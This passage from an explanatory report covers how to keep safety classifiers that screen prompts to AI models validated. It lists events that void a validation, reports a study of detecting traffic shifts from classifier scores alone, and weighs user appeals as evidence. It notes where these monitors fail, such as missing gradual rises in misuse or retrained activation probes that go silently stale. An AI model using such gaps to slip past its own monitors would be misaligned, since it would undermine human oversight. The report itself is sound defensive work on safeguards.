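Both assessments examined how companies use AI internally, so they are not evidence about classifiers that screen users. The method could still work for those classifiers, because evaluators can use it to check whether a monitor covers the right activity and whether staff respond properly to its flags. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to keep editorial control, with companies redacting only sensitive information.

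### Events that void a validation

| Event | Why the old results may not apply | Minimum to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained guarded model | Its activations and answers may differ | All tests for an activation probe; answer and jailbreak tests for a separate classifier |
| Changed policy | Some labels are now wrong | Relabel the affected items and recalculate the error rates |
| New product, language or tool | The old test set lacks this kind of input | FPR and recall on the new input, followed by a shadow run |
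| New attack | The measured recall doesn't cover it | Tests on variations of the attack, and the FPR after any fix |
| Retrained classifier or changed threshold | The classifier makes different decisions | Fixed benign and prohibited test sets, followed by a shadow run |

Activation probes need the most retesting because an old probe may still produce plausible scores after the guarded model is retrained, even though it no longer detects misuse.

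The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, which is too often to run a month-long shadow test before each update. A provider that updates this often could instead run a fixed set of benign requests and attacks before each update, and withdraw the update if either error rate rises by more than a set amount. It would still need a full validation at regular intervals, because many small changes can add up and developers may gradually tune the classifier to the fixed set.

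The EU code requires companies to update their report when a model's capabilities or uses change materially, or after a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. A provider could use the same schedule for its classifiers, but attacks can spread in much less than six months.

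### Detecting changes in live traffic

Traffic can also change without announcement. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a way to detect such changes from the classifier's scores alone, without new labels. The study covered four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

The method saves a reference set of scores from normal traffic and compares it with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

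D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the method on 50 streams of benign prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

Each test stream contained 500 benign prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks or prompts in Singlish. Leong ran 800 tests across the four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each test had a paired control stream with only benign prompts. A detection counted as valid if the alarm came after the change and the control stream triggered no alarm.

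The method correctly detected 694 of the 800 shifts (86.8%). In the other 106 shifted streams, it raised a false alarm before the change. It also raised false alarms in 45 control streams (5.6%). With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because the shifts were large and sudden. A set of mostly harmful prompts replaced all the benign ones. Leong also notes that the test measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, the KS method detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of the prompts changed. On a service where 1 conversation in 100,000 is prohibited, misuse could increase a hundredfold and still make up only 1 conversation in 1,000, far below that level. The method is therefore better at detecting a new product or a broken input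 than a rise in misuse.

Ordinary variety in benign prompts can also cause false alarms. When Leong tested one classifier on a mixture of benign prompts that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. Even a low rate could be unmanageable for a large service. If a service receives 10 million prompts a day and tests them in stretches of 500, a 5.6% false alarm rate per stretch would produce about 1,100 false alarms a day. A large provider would need to sample its traffic or set the threshold for a much longer period.

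Staff should investigate when an alarm goes off. They can first look for a software change, a product launch or a news event, and check whether the shift is limited to one product or language. They should then run the fixed test sets, send planted attacks and have reviewers label recent conversations from every score band. If error rates have worsened, the provider can restore an earlier version, soften the action the classifier triggers or limit access while it retrains the classifier. If error rates haven't worsened, the provider should update the reference scores and record why.

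Automatic correction is risky. After an alarm, Leong reweighted old labelled examples to resemble the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, every example ended up with the same minimum weight, so the correction did almost nothing, and there was no warning that it had failed.

### Appeals as evidence

Appeals can reveal mistakes that no tester thought to look for. The EU code lists user feedback among its examples of monitoring after release, but no provider appears to have published the results of appeals against an intent classifier.

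Appeals can't measure the error rate, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others. Suppose a provider wrongly bans 600 security workers and 300 students, and 10% of the security workers appeal but only 1% of the students do. The provider receives 60 appeals from security workers and three from students. Students are a third of the wrongly banned users but send fewer than 5% of the appeals.

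Whether users appeal also depends on how severe and visible the action is. Few people will appeal a fallback that barely affects them, and nobody can appeal an action they don't know about, as with the hidden safeguard on Fable 5. Malicious users may also appeal, either to recover an account or to learn how they were detected. To find the errors that appeals miss, reviewers should read a random sample of all flags without knowing which users appealed.

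Appeal outcomes are also unreliable labels. Google refused to restore the San Francisco father's account even after the police found no crime, so a rejected appeal doesn't prove that a flag was correct. A successful appeal may only mean that the user told a convincing story.

Appeals come only from users the classifier flagged, not from those it missed, so they put pressure on a provider to flag less. The provider should measure recall again before making any change in response to appeals.
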